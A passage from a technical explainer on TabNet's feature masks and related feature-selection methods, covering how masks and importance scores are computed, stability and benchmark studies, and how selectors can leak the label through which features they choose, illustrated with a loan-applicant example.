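A hidden feature enters the feature transformer as 0, which is also the value for an average applicant. Step 1 therefore processes B as a person of average age. Unlike INVASE's predictor, the feature transformers don't receive the mask, so they can't distinguish a hidden value from an average one.

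After the last step, TabNet adds up the first lists and applies one final layer of weights:

$$d_{\text{out}}=\sum_{i=1}^{N_{\text{steps}}}\mathrm{ReLU}(d[i]),\qquad \text{output}=W_{\text{final}}\,d_{\text{out}}.$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. When the task is to choose between classes, softmax turns the output into probabilities.

### How earlier masks change later ones

The prior scale exists to spread attention over the features. After each step TabNet multiplies a feature's prior scale by $\gamma$ minus the weight that the feature has just received:

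$$P[i]=\prod_{k=1}^{i}\big(\gamma-M[k]\big).$$

The user sets $\gamma$, usually between 1 and 2. With $\gamma=1.5$, the first mask of $(0.6, 0.4, 0)$ gives prior scales of $(0.9, 1.1, 1.5)$. At step 2, these scales give more weight to age and less to missed payments. Suppose the attentive transformer produces the scores in this table.

| Feature | Score | Prior scale | Product | Weight | Weight without the prior scale |
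|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 0.30 | 0.9 | 0.270 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Savings | 0.75 | 1.1 | 0.825 | 0.5 | 0.55 |
| Age | 0.55 | 1.5 | 0.825 | 0.5 | 0.35 |

Age ends up with the same weight as savings although its score was lower. A weight at a later step therefore reflects both the feature's score and how little the earlier steps used it. With more steps, the effect of earlier use can easily outweigh the score. In a network with five steps and $\gamma=1.5$, a feature that no mask has yet selected has a prior scale of $1.5^4$, or about 5, at the last step, which raises a score of 0.2 to about 1. A feature that had a weight of 0.5 at each of the first four steps has a prior scale of 1, which leaves its score unchanged.

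The prior scale is meant to steer TabNet away from features it has already used, but it does the opposite when scores are negative. A prior scale below 1 moves a negative score up towards zero, and one above 1 pushes it further down. Negative scores are common, because batch normalisation centres each feature's scores near zero unless training shifts them. Suppose two features both score −0.2 at step 2, and the first had all the weight at step 1. With $\gamma=1.5$ their prior scales are 0.5 and 1.5, so the products are −0.1 and −0.3. If these are the only features, sparsemax gives 0.6 to the feature already used and 0.4 to the new one.

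For a similar reason, setting $\gamma=1$ does not force the network to use each feature at only one step, although Arık and Pfister say it does. Suppose missed payments had a weight of 1 at step 1. The prior scale is then $1-1=0$, so the product is 0 at every later step, whatever the score. But sparsemax can give a product of 0 a positive weight. If savings have a product of 0.2 and age has −0.5, the list is $(0, 0.2, -0.5)$ and $\tau$ is −0.4, which gives weights of $(0.4, 0.6, 0)$. The network therefore uses missed payments again, with a weight of 0.4.

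A feature whose product is 0 stays out of the mask only if the threshold is at least 0, which happens exactly when the positive products add up to 1 or more. In the example they add up to 0.2, so a feature with a product of 0 still enters the mask. The same can happen to missing values in the R version, which sets their prior scale to 0 at the start. To guarantee that a feature is excluded, a program would have to set its product to minus infinity instead of 0.

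In practice the claim fails earlier, as sciengineer pointed out in the bug report, which the maintainers relabelled as a research idea. A mask's weights add up to 1, so a feature can have a weight of 1 only if every other feature has 0, which rarely happens in a table with many columns. In B's example, with $\gamma=1$, the first mask leaves prior scales of $(0.4, 0.6, 1)$, so all three features remain available. $\gamma$ is more accurately described as a setting that discourages reuse when scores are positive.

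### The penalty on spread-out masks

Sparsemax permits zeros but doesn't guarantee many of them. TabNet therefore adds a penalty to the loss during training, based on entropy, which measures how evenly a mask spreads its weight:

$$L_{\text{sparse}}=-\frac{1}{N_{\text{steps}}\,N_{\text{rows}}}\sum_{i}\sum_{b}\sum_{j}M_{b,j}[i]\,\log\big(M_{b,j}[i]+\epsilon\big).$$

The sums run over the steps $i$, the rows $b$ in the batch and the features $j$. The small constant $\epsilon$ avoids taking the logarithm of zero. A mask with all its weight on one feature has an entropy of 0. B's two masks have entropies of 0.67 and 0.69, so the penalty for this row is their average, 0.68. The softmax weights in the earlier table have an entropy of 1.04.

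The coefficient $\lambda_{\text{sparse}}$ sets the strength of the penalty. Arık and Pfister used 0.02 for Syn1 and 0.0001 for the census table. At 0.0001, B's masks add 0.00007 to the loss, while predicting the default with a probability of 0.6 adds 0.51. A penalty this weak probably has little influence on the masks.

The penalty also applies to each mask separately, so three masks that each select a different single feature incur no penalty, although together they use three features. A TabNet with sparse masks can therefore use many features for each row, and *InterpreTabNet* (2024) found that a TabNet with only two steps used every feature in a table. INVASE and LSPIN instead penalize each feature that the predictor receives.

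### From masks to one importance score

With five steps, a row has five masks, and most users want a single list. Averaging the masks would treat every step as equally important, but some steps add much more to $d_{\text{out}}$ than others. Arık and Pfister measure the size of a step by adding up its non-negative outputs,

$$\eta[i]=\sum_{c}\mathrm{ReLU}\big(d_c[i]\big),$$

where $c$ runs over the numbers in the list $d[i]$. They then weight each mask by the size of its step:

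$$M_{\text{agg},j}=\frac{\sum_i \eta[i]\,M_j[i]}{\sum_j\sum_i \eta[i]\,M_j[i]}.$$

Suppose that $d[i]$ has only two numbers.

| Step | $d[i]$ | After ReLU | Step size | Missed payments | Savings | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, −1) | (3, 0) | 3 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 2 | (−2, 1) | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Aggregate importance | | | | 0.45 | 0.425 | 0.125 |

The numerator is $3\times0.6+1\times0=1.8$ for missed payments, 1.7 for savings and 0.5 for age. These add up to 4, which is the denominator. The denominator always equals the sum of the step sizes, because each mask adds up to 1. Aggregate importance is therefore a weighted average of the masks, here with three quarters of the weight on step 1 and one quarter on step 2.

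The weighting can be useful when one mask is noisy. mlverse's *Interpretation tools*, a guide to the R version, trains TabNet on an artificial table in which only features 3 to 6 matter. The guide describes the first mask as capturing a lot of noise, while the other two concentrate on the right features. In the aggregate, the irrelevant features are close to zero, presumably because the noisy step had a small step size and its mask contributed little.

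The scores are not always comparable between programs. The R version leaves out the division, so B's scores would be 1.8, 1.7 and 0.5, and another applicant with the same masks but outputs twice as large would have scores twice as high.

A step can also affect the prediction when its $\eta$ is 0. If both outputs at step 1 had been negative, $\eta[1]$ would have been 0, and aggregate importance would have equaled the second mask, with zero for missed payments. But TabNet computed the second mask from $a[1]$, which came from missed payments and savings. A feature that only helps to choose other features, as employment does in the full loan table, could therefore have zero importance. If the outputs are negative at every step, the formula divides zero by zero, although the network still makes a prediction.

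### Why a mask weight is not a contribution

Arık and Pfister state that a feature with a mask weight of 0 should contribute nothing to the decision, and that if $f_i$ were linear, the weight would correspond to the feature's importance. They acknowledge that the steps are not linear and present aggregate importance as a simple proposal. The first statement is right about the masked row, as long as the mask comes from sparsemax and not softmax, but a feature with a weight of 0 can still affect the choice of masks.

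The second statement would not hold even in a linear network. A linear step computes

$$\sum_j w_j\,M_j\,x_j,$$

where $w_j$ is the learned coefficient for feature $j$. The contribution of a feature is the product of all three numbers. Suppose the coefficients at step 1 are 0.1 for missed payments and −3 for savings.

| Feature | Coefficient | Mask weight | Standardised value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
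| Missed payments | 0.1 | 0.6 | 2.0 | 0.12 |
| Savings | −3 | 0.4 | −0.5 | 0.60 |

Savings contribute five times as much as missed payments, even though savings have the lower mask weight. For an applicant with exactly average savings, they would contribute 0 whatever their mask weight. Arık and Pfister may have meant importance as sensitivity, which is how fast the output changes as the feature changes. With the mask held fixed, the sensitivity is $w_j M_j$. This still includes the coefficient $w_j$, so a large coefficient can make up for a small mask weight, as with any soft mask.

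Batch normalisation can undo a small mask weight without any change in the coefficient. Suppose the mask gives savings a weight of 0.1 in every row, and one of the sums in the feature transformer depends only on savings, with a coefficient of 2. The sum is then 0.2 times the standardised savings, so its standard deviation over the batch is 0.2. Batch normalisation divides by 0.2, which restores the standardised savings to full size. A weight of 1 would make the sum and its standard deviation ten times larger and give the same result. The weight is fully undone only if it is about the same in all rows. If savings have a weight of 0.1 for B and 0.9 for other people, the normalised value for B is still much smaller than it would be with a weight of 0.9.

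Intermediate weights cause another difficulty, which is raised in the opening comment of *Research : Binary Mask vs Sparse Mask?*, a discussion among users and developers of the PyTorch version. Its example is a weight of 0.5 that turns an age of 50 into 25, the same value that later layers would receive from a real 25 or from a third of 75. Batch normalisation changes the arithmetic a little. B's age of 51 is one standard deviation above the average, and a weight of 0.5 halves that distance, so at step 2 B's masked age is the same as that of a 44-year-old with a weight of 1. The objection still stands, because a single number is used to represent both how old B is and how much age matters.

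The proposal in that discussion was to restrict the masks to zeros and ones and to measure importance from the outputs of the feature transformers. One participant had tried a similar approach, using a very steep function that pushed every weight above zero towards 1. It made little difference to the results, and the gradients exploded. Another doubted that binary masks would improve predictions much, since a network can learn to work with scaled values. That may well be true, but the network's ability to do so doesn't help a person interpret the mask.

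Real feature transformers are nonlinear, so features can act jointly. In Syn1, the label depends on the product of two features. A step that computes this product needs both features, and the calculation does not determine how to divide the credit between them. The step's mask could be $(0.5, 0.5)$ or $(0.8, 0.2)$, with the layers after the mask adjusting for the difference.

The step size, finally, ignores the last layer of the network. For two classes, the final weights amount to one number for each entry of $d_{\text{out}}$, and the weighted sum is the log-odds of default. B's $d_{\text{out}}$ is $(3, 1)$. Suppose the final weights are −0.2 and 1.0. The log-odds are then

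$$-0.2\times3+1.0\times1=0.4,$$

which is a default probability of 60%. Step 1 lowered the log-odds by 0.6 and step 2 raised them by 1.0. Yet step 1 has three quarters of the weight in the aggregate, and missed payments come out on top with 0.45. A loan officer who saw this list next to a prediction of default would conclude that the missed payments counted against B, whereas the only step that used them made default look less likely.

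Aggregate importance cannot show this, because it has no sign. It also isn't computed separately for each class, so B's scores are the same for "default" and "no default", and a task with ten classes has one list of scores for all ten. If a final weight were zero, the corresponding output would have no effect on the prediction but would still add to the step size. The TensorFlow version by aruberts accidentally demonstrates this kind of mismatch. It passes only the last step's output to the final layer, so the earlier steps affect the prediction only through the masks they lead to, but its importance scores still count the outputs of all the steps.

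Part of this is easy to repair. Because the final layer is linear, the score for class $k$ is an exact sum over the steps, and the share of step $i$ is

$$W_k\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(d[i]),$$

where $W_k$ contains the final weights for that class. For B, these shares are −0.6 and +1.0. They have a sign, they belong to a class, and they add up to the network's actual output. But the −0.6 belongs to missed payments and savings together. Dividing it between them takes an attribution method such as SHAP, and the answer will depend on whether the masks stay fixed when the values change.

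## Tests of whether the masks find the right features

TabNet's importance scores can mislead in theory, but they may still identify the right features in practice. The simplest check uses tables where the features that determine the label are known. Arık and Pfister trained TabNet on 10,000 rows of each of the tables Syn1 to Syn6 and measured how well it predicted the labels of new rows. The results below are AUROCs.

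| Model | Syn1 | Syn2 | Syn3 | Syn4 | Syn5 | Syn6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network with all eleven features | 0.578 | 0.789 | 0.854 | 0.558 | 0.662 | 0.692 |
| Network with only the relevant features | 0.686 | 0.873 | 0.900 | 0.774 | 0.784 | 0.858 |
| INVASE | 0.690 | 0.877 | 0.902 | 0.787 | 0.784 | 0.877 |
| TabNet | 0.682 | 0.892 | 0.897 | 0.776 | 0.789 | 0.878 |

TabNet and INVASE predict about equally well, and TabNet needs less than a third as many parameters. But these scores measure prediction, and a good prediction doesn't prove that the mask was right. The second network in the table scored 0.774 on Syn4, almost the same as TabNet, even though it received the same features for every row (all those that matter in any row).

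TabNet beat that network by 0.019 on Syn2, where the same four features matter in every row and the other network had only those four as input. TabNet's architecture evidently helps prediction in ways unrelated to selection, so its 0.020 lead on Syn6 may not come from choosing features for each row. *InterpreTabNet* nevertheless counts good prediction scores on these six tables as evidence of faithfulness.

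Yoon had measured INVASE's selections directly, whereas Arık and Pfister published pictures of TabNet's masks for Syn2 and Syn4. In the Syn2 pictures, the irrelevant features get almost no weight, and in Syn4 one mask concentrates on feature 11, the control feature. According to a footnote, these masks come from networks trained on 10 million rows instead of 10,000, because this made the masks sharper. The networks were also larger and had a weaker sparsity penalty. The pictures therefore show what TabNet's masks can look like with far more labelled rows than most tables in finance or medicine have.

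The artificial table in mlverse's guide to the R version has a more ordinary size, with 5,000 rows and ten columns, V01 to V10. The label is "yes" if the four relevant columns, V03 to V06, add up to more than zero, so all four matter equally. These four are by far the most important, according to the guide's text. But the top five in mlverse's own description of the chart are V03, V06, V04, V10 and V05, in that order, which places the irrelevant V10 above the relevant V05. V10 is also one of two columns that stand out in the third mask, although that mask is described in the text as focused on the right features.

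*TabOmics* (2026) scores such a ranking by its recovery AUROC, the probability that a relevant feature ranks above an irrelevant one. The R example has 4 relevant and 6 irrelevant features, which make 4 × 6 = 24 pairs. Only the pair V05 and V10 is in the wrong order, so the ranking scores 23/24, or about 0.96. Despite this high score, one of the top four columns is irrelevant.

Either the mask or the network could be at fault. A network that ignored V05 would still predict about 83% of the labels correctly, and the mask's low score for V05 would then describe the network accurately. If the network did much better than 83%, it must have used V05 more than the ranking suggests. The guide gives no accuracy figure, so both explanations remain possible. The masks did better on the guide's second example, a simplified Syn4. The control feature, V10, received high importance in every row, and V01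 and V02 stood out in the rows where they matter.

### Ten runs on the same data

The R example is a single training run. Training starts from random weights, so another run on the same data gives a different network, possibly with different masks. Uçar and Hajiramezanali (2022), in *Parameter Averaging for Feature Ranking*, tested how much feature rankings depend on this random start.

The artificial table SynRank has ten features, f1 to f10, and 10,000 rows each for training and testing. In 45% of the rows, f6 lies near −10 and makes the label 1. In another 35%, f1 lies near 10 and makes the label 0. In the remaining 20%, every feature has ordinary values around zero and the label depends on f2. The correct ranking is therefore f6, f1, then f2, based on the share of rows in which each determines the label. The other seven features are irrelevant.

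They trained each method ten times. The counts below come from their list of rankings. XTab is their own method.

| Method | Correct order of the top three | Correct top three in any order |
|---|---|---|
| TabNet | 4 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| INVASE | 3 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| L2X | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Saliency maps (an attribution method based on gradients) | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| XTab | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

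All ten TabNet networks predicted at least 99.6% of the test labels correctly, so low accuracy can't explain the errors. (The paper's formula makes the labels in the last group partly random, which would limit accuracy to about 93%. Uçar and Hajiramezanali presumably gave each row its likelier label instead of drawing one.)

In three runs, TabNet selected the right three features in the wrong order. That order may accurately describe how those networks work, because a network can first check whether f1 is near 10, use f6 only if it isn't, and still predict every label correctly. L2X and INVASE may have lost points for the same reason.

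The other three failures are worse, because an irrelevant feature took third place ahead of f2. In one of these runs, TabNet ranked f3 above f2 while predicting 99.99% of the labels correctly. Without f2, a network would have to guess in a fifth of the rows, and its accuracy would be about 90%. This network must therefore have used f2, and it almost certainly didn't rely on f3, so the importance scores ranked the two features in the wrong order. This probably happened because f2 matters in only a fifth of the rows, so its average importance is low and a little noise in the masks can exceed it.

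Conventional methods ranked SynRank's features correctly. Uçar and Hajiramezanali also trained a random forest and a gradient boosting classifier, both built from decision trees, and ranked the features by permutation importance, which measures how much shuffling one column worsens a model's predictions.

### Averaging over runs

XTab, the remedy that Uçar and Hajiramezanali propose, makes use of the differences between runs. It trains a small mask-generating network ten times from different random starts and averages the ten sets of weights. It then averages the resulting network's masks over the test rows to rank the features. The averaged network had a higher loss than the individual ones, but it put the features in the right order more reliably. This is surprising because averaging the weights of separately trained networks often produces a bad network.

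To restore accuracy, XTab then freezes the averaged mask generator, adds a new one, and trains once more. The predictor uses the sum of the two generators' masks, but the explanation shows only the frozen generator's mask. If the new generator's mask includes B's age and the frozen generator's doesn't, age can affect the prediction without appearing in the explanation, which is a serious weakness for anyone who wants to explain a decision.

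Uçar and Hajiramezanali acknowledge that the averaged masks favour features that matter across the whole table, which biases the explanation of any single row. In the loan table, features that matter only for a small group of self-employed borrowers could be missing from those borrowers' explanations. The method also works less well when the mask generator has many layers. It is a reasonable way to rank a table's columns but a poor substitute for instance-wise selection.

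*Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (2026) compares two other ways of combining ten models, on artificial tables with 20 features and 512 rows. The first computes feature importance for each model and averages the results. The second combines the models into one and computes importance for the combination. The second gave substantially more accurate importance estimates, and its rankings changed less from one part of the data to another. It also gives the bank an explanation of the model that makes the decisions. With TabNet, however, the bank would have to give up the masks, because ten combined networks have ten sets of them. The explanation would have to come from a method that works from outside the model, such as SHAP.

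### Measuring stability on real data

Real tables don't come with a correct ranking of features, but researchers can still check whether different runs agree. Wa, Lu and Wang (2023) propose a score for this, called InterpreStability, in *Stable and Interpretable Deep Learning for Tabular Data*. They train a model several times, list the feature importances from each run and compute the correlation between every pair of lists. Each correlation then earns a fixed number of points.

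| Correlation between two runs | Points |
|---|---|
| 0.9 to 1 | 1.0 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.6 |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 0 to 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Below 0 | 0 |

InterpreStability is the average number of points, unless all the correlations are above 0.9, in which case it is the average correlation. Wa and colleagues computed it for TabNet on records of credit-card holders in Taiwan, where the task is to predict default. With 2,333 training rows, 29% of the pairs of runs had a correlation below 0.3, 27% were between 0.3 and 0.5, 33% between 0.5 and 0.7, and 11% between 0.7 and 0.9. The score is

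$$0.29\times0.2+0.27\times0.4+0.33\times0.6+0.11\times0.8=0.45.$$

They compared TabNet with their own modified version, which adds layers to the attentive transformer and replaces sparsemax with entmax. This version is also called InterpreTabNet, but it is a different network from the one mentioned above.

| Training rows | TabNet | InterpreTabNet (Wa and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| 2,333 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
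| 5,000 | 0.47 | 0.63 |
| 10,000 | 0.59 | 0.62 |

TabNet's stability is low with the two smaller samples and moderate with 10,000 rows, by Wa and colleagues' scale. More data seems to help, which fits the sharper masks that Arık and Pfister obtained from 10 million rows. The modified network scored 0.977 on the full dataset of 30,000 cardholders, while LightGBM, a method based on decision trees, scored 0.972 and a random forest scored 0.993. Wa and colleagues give no score for the original TabNet on the full dataset.

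InterpreStability uses the ordinary correlation between scores, which depends heavily on the largest ones. If missed payments receive half the importance in every run and the other features share the rest at random, the correlations will be high even though most of the ranking is noise. A more basic limitation is that a stable ranking can be wrong, since a program that always listed age first, whatever the data, would get a perfect score.

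### Why disagreement with SHAP settles little

Researchers can also check importance scores on real data against prior knowledge or other methods. Arık and Pfister used a table of mushrooms in which odour alone distinguishes edible from poisonous ones with more than 98.5% accuracy. TabNet gave odour 43% of the total importance, which they contrast with the under 30% an earlier paper reported for three attribution methods. TabNet did put weight on the right feature, but the comparison is weak because nobody knows the correct percentage. TabNet classified every test mushroom correctly, so it probably also used other features, which should receive some of the importance.

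Arık and Pfister list how several methods rank twelve features of the Adult Census Income table, and they call TabNet's ranking consistent with the others.

| Feature | SHAP | XGBoost | TabNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Marital status | 2 | 10 | 9 |
| Capital gain | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| Relationship | 4 | 8 | 5 |
| Education | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Occupation | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| Hours per week | 7 | 2 | 7 |
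| Gender | 8 | 12 | 8 |
| Capital loss | 9 | 6 | 4 |
| Work class | 10 | 7 | 10 |
| Native country | 11 | 9 | 12 |
| Race | 12 | 11 | 11 |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two such rankings agree. It is 1 for identical rankings, around 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. With $d$ as the difference between a feature's two ranks, the correlation between TabNet and SHAP is

$$1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{12\,(12^2-1)}=1-\frac{6\times104}{1716}=0.64.$$

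Nearly half of the 104 comes from marital status, which is second for SHAP and ninth for TabNet, so "consistent" is a generous description of how well the two agree. But SHAP and XGBoost agree even less, at 0.48, while TabNet and XGBoost reach 0.71. Disagreement with SHAP would therefore count more heavily against XGBoost's own scores than against TabNet.

The SHAP ranking also comes from earlier work, so it describes a different model of the census data. Models can differ in which of two overlapping columns they use. Anyone whose relationship entry is "husband" or "wife" is married, so a network that uses the relationship column gains little from marital status. TabNet may have ranked marital status ninth because the model hardly used that column.

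*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) measured how common such differences are, using four tree-based models and logistic regression on 24 datasets. It compared SHAP rankings only for rows where all five models predicted the same class. In 35.4% of the comparisons, the rank correlation between two models was below 0.5. In the Adult Census table, XGBoost's top features were typically marital status, relationship and occupation, while logistic regression's were education, sex and age. The models' average test accuracies were close, at 79% for logistic regression and 82% to 83% for the tree-based models.

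In a further comparison that included neural networks, the explanations from a neural network and a tree-based model had an average correlation of 0.51. TabNet's 0.64 compares well with this, although it is for a ranking over the whole table and Thackshanaramana's figures are for single rows. Two models can reach the same class by different calculations, so both explanations can be right even when they differ.

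SHAP can also rank features differently from one run to the next. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, kept the model and the row fixed and ran SHAP five times, each time drawing the stand-in values from a different sample of 100 rows. In one test, on a neural network that predicted credit problems from ten features, the top-ranked feature differed in 42.9% of the comparisons between two runs. A better way of choosing the sample lowered this to 32.0%. The scores changed little, but a small change can reorder features whose scores are nearly equal.

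The problem was less serious on two smaller datasets, where the top feature stayed first in about 96% of the runs. For tree-based models, programs can compute SHAP values exactly, and Thackshanaramana got identical results from ten repetitions. But TabNet isn't tree-based, so anyone who checks its masks against SHAP should run SHAP several times and compare the scores as well as the ranks. The SHAP values must also come from the same TabNet network that produced the masks.

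A deletion test removes the highest-ranked features first and tracks the prediction, as in the experiment on LendingClub loans. It checks a ranking against the model's behaviour, so it doesn't need a second explanation. *TabSHAP* (2026) applies a deletion test to a language model that classifies rows written out as text, including rows from Adult Census. Removing entries in random order serves as a control, because the probability of the originally predicted class would eventually fall with any ranking.

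One could test TabNet's masks by replacing feature values with column averages in order of aggregate importance, then comparing the results with those from SHAP's order and a random order. Changing a value would also change the masks, so the test would detect features, such as employment, that may matter only because they help TabNet choose other features. Detecting leakage requires different tests. *TabSHAP* and *TabOmics* both apply their tests to other models, and the ten runs on SynRank probably remain the clearest evidence about TabNet's masks.

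### TabNet's accuracy today

TabNet became known for its accuracy as well as its masks. Arık and Pfister compared it with boosted-tree models such as XGBoost and CatBoost, which add up the predictions of many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before it.

| Task | TabNet's accuracy | Best boosted trees |
|---|---|---|
| Type of forest from maps and terrain | 97.0% | 89.3% |
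| Poker hands | 99.2% | 71.1% |
| Higgs boson detection | 78.8% | 77.0% |

On four further tables, with data on customers and household incomes, TabNet was level with boosted trees or up to 0.3 percentage points behind.

The two large wins deserve some caution. For the forest data, Arık and Pfister tuned TabNet's settings but took those for the boosted trees from an earlier study. In the poker table, fixed rules determine every label, so a short program that applies them is always right. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025), a continually updated benchmark of 51 real tables, excludes data from deterministic functions because such data is unlike real prediction tasks.

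TabNet has done much worse in recent comparisons across many datasets. In *Hyperbolic Manifold Constrained Tabular Neural Network*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2026) ranked it against more than 30 other methods on TALENT, a collection of 300 datasets.

| Method | Predicting a class (200 datasets, 36 methods) | Predicting a number (100 datasets, 34 methods) |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3 | 2nd | 1st |
| CatBoost | 7th | 5th |
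| TabNet | 33rd | 26th |

TabPFN-3 is a tabular foundation model, and models of this kind have overtaken boosted trees on most standard benchmarks. *Thinking in Depth* (2026) compares 17 methods on 300 datasets, and the foundation model TabFM has an average rank of 4.0, compared with 11.2 for a tuned CatBoost. In *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), Prior Labs reports that its latest model, TabPFN-3.5, ranks first of 89 methods on TabArena, and that every method in the top ten is either a foundation model or an automated system that tunes and combines many models.

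TabNet's low position doesn't reflect neural networks in general. Erickson and colleagues launched TabArena with 16 models, not including TabNet, and found that the best neural networks trained from scratch matched or beat boosted trees after tuning and combining several versions. Prior Labs reports that networks trained from scratch still do best in some harder settings, namely on large tables, on rows from a later period than the training data, and on groups that the training data lacked. A bank is in a similar position when it uses past loans to judge new applicants.

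A faithful mask is useful to applicant B even if the bank's network predicts poorly, but an economist who studies default needs the network to have found the real pattern. If TabNet never learned that missed payments matter for self-employed people, a perfectly faithful mask will omit missed payments, and the economist will draw a false conclusion about borrowers.

High accuracy does not guarantee that the masks find the right features either, since TabNet predicted almost every label in SynRank correctly while ranking irrelevant features too high. But accuracy is easy to check. Before interpreting TabNet's masks, the economist can train CatBoost or TabPFN on the same loans. If either predicts default clearly better, the data contain a pattern that TabNet has missed and its masks cannot show.

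## How a mask can give away the answer

A selector can reveal the answer through its choice of features, regardless of their values. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, give an example in which the task is to tell bacterial pneumonia from a common cold. The selector reads the patient's whole record, including symptoms, vital signs and lab results, and passes one feature to the predictor. It passes on the patient's height if the record makes pneumonia likely, and the patient's hair colour otherwise.

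Neither height nor hair colour is evidence of pneumonia. But a predictor that has learned that the selector picks height when it detects pneumonia can answer "pneumonia" whenever it receives a height, whether that is 150 or 190 centimetres, and it will be right as often as a model with the entire record. This is called leakage, because the selector makes the diagnosis and encodes it in its choice of feature. A doctor who read the explanation would wrongly conclude that the patient's height mattered.

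Ordinary training can produce such a code. Suppose that early in training the selector happens to pick age slightly more often for applicants who default. The predictor can then lower its loss by raising the probability of default whenever it receives an age. This rewards the selector for picking age for likely defaulters, so it does so more consistently and the code becomes more reliable. Jethani and colleagues trace the problem to the way the two networks adapt to each other.

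Because each selected feature adds a penalty, a mask that encodes the answer incurs a smaller penalty than one that gives a real explanation. For example, 60% of people like applicant B default, and the penalty per feature is $\lambda=0.05$.

| What the predictor receives | Average log-likelihood | Price | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment, savings and missed payments | −0.67 | 0.15 | −0.82 |
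| Age, as a code for "60% risk" | −0.67 | 0.05 | −0.72 |

The predictions are equally good, and the code incurs a smaller penalty. B would hear that age decided the case, although age has no effect on default in this example.

### When one feature is enough

Jethani and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the best solution to the training problem selects at most one feature per row. Their proof applies to selectors that keep or hide each feature independently, as INVASE's does. They assume that each row fully determines its label, that there are no more classes than features, and that the penalty rises with every extra feature selected.

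The proof works by counting masks. A table with $D$ features has $D$ masks that select exactly one feature, plus one that selects nothing. If there are at most $D$ classes, each class can have its own mask. The selector classifies the whole row and outputs the mask for that class, and the predictor maps the mask back to the class. Every prediction is then correct, so the log-likelihood is zero, its maximum. Selecting two or more features could not improve the predictions and would increase the penalty for selecting features.

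Nearly every classification table has fewer classes than features. The loan table has two classes and six features. Labels that follow from the row with certainty are rarer, but a code can also convey a probability. It then needs more masks, one for each level of risk that the selector wants to distinguish. The number of masks with at most $J$ features is

$$\sum_{i=0}^{J}\binom{D}{i}.$$

The loan table has 22 possible masks with at most two features, enough to encode the risk of default in steps of five percentage points. A table with 100 columns has 101 masks with at most one feature, one for each whole percentage from 0 to 100. This extension of the proof shows that such a code exists, but not that training will find it.

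L2X can learn to encode the answer in its choice of features. Jethani and colleagues trained it on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with 784 pixels per image, and let it select one pixel per image. It classified 96.0% of the test images correctly, compared with 97.8% for a network that received every pixel. They then gave the selected pixels to EVAL-X, a checking model that had been trained on random selections and so could not have learned the code. Its accuracy was 11.4%, about the same as guessing among ten digits. This shows that L2X conveyed the digit almost entirely through the pixel's position, not its brightness.

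The same comparison was run on chest X-rays, where the task was to recognise an enlarged heart. About half the patients had one, so guessing would be right about half the time.

| Task | Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy with the checking model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| Digits | INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| X-rays | L2X | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| X-rays | INVASE | at least 73.0% | 52.3% |

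On the X-rays, both methods nearly matched the 78.0% reached by a network given the full image, but the parts they selected were of little use to the checking model. Two radiologists also ranked four methods' selections on 50 X-rays by whether they gave enough information for a diagnosis. L2X came last, with an average rank of 3.57.

INVASE's result on the digits is harder to interpret. It selected much the same pixels for every digit, so its masks could encode little about which digit was shown, and part of the drop may reflect a weakness of the checking model. The clearest codes besides L2X's came from a comparison method that Jethani and colleagues built, which they trained jointly, as in INVASE. It marked digits such as 1 and 7 by selecting very few pixels or none.

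### Why the control feature goes missing

An explanation consisting of one background pixel is obviously absurd, but in a table with a control feature, leakage can produce lists of selected features that look sensible.

In the loan table, the selector may leave out employment because the predictor can already infer which formula applies from the other selected features. Yoon gave the same reason for INVASE's failure on Syn5. Leaving employment out gives equally good predictions with one fewer feature, so it scores higher by $\lambda$.

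Jethani and colleagues proved this for any label that follows a decision tree, provided that each branch ends in a formula with its own distinct set of features. The optimal selection then omits control features, which serve only to choose the branch. Strictly speaking, the proof compares just two selectors, one that includes the control features and one that leaves them out. It shows that including them alongside the features in the formula cannot be optimal, but there may be codes that use even fewer features.

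The omission matters to the people who receive the explanations. A salaried applicant might have the same age, income, years in the job, savings and missed payments as B. The bank approves the salaried applicant, listing income and years in the job as the reasons, and rejects B, listing savings and missed payments. Both lists name features that matter, but neither includes employment, the only difference between the two people and therefore the reason for the different outcomes. A salaried applicant who is thinking of becoming self-employed would not learn from the list that the change could lead to a rejection.

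The table shows how often Jethani and colleagues found feature 11, the control feature of Syn4 to Syn6, among the selected features.

| Table | L2X | INVASE |
|---|---|---|
| Syn4 | 24.3% | 41.1% |
| Syn5 | 31.2% | 47.2% |
| Syn6 | 61.5% | 37.6% |

The correct rate is 100%, while the proof predicts 0%. Jethani and colleagues give a separate reason why each method departs from that prediction. INVASE's training stopped short of the optimum. L2X has no penalty per feature, so if the user allows more features than the code needs, nothing discourages it from also selecting feature 11. This fits its high rate on Syn6, where they let it select five features. Every row there has four relevant features besides feature 11, which leaves one place for feature 11.

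The predictors evidently got some of the missing information from the masks. On Syn4, INVASE's predictor had an AUROC of 0.803. Jethani and colleagues trained a separate model for each of the 2,048 subsets of features, so that each model could use only the values in its subset. These models reached 0.767 with INVASE's selections.

### Defining leakage

Puli and colleagues, who call leakage encoding, define it by comparing two probabilities. Suppose a selector has chosen the set of features $S$, and their values are $a$. One can ask how likely a label is among all rows with these values, or only among those for which the selector also chose $S$. The selector leaks if the answers differ,

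$$p(y\mid x_S=a,\ \text{selector chose } S)\;\neq\;p(y\mid x_S=a),$$

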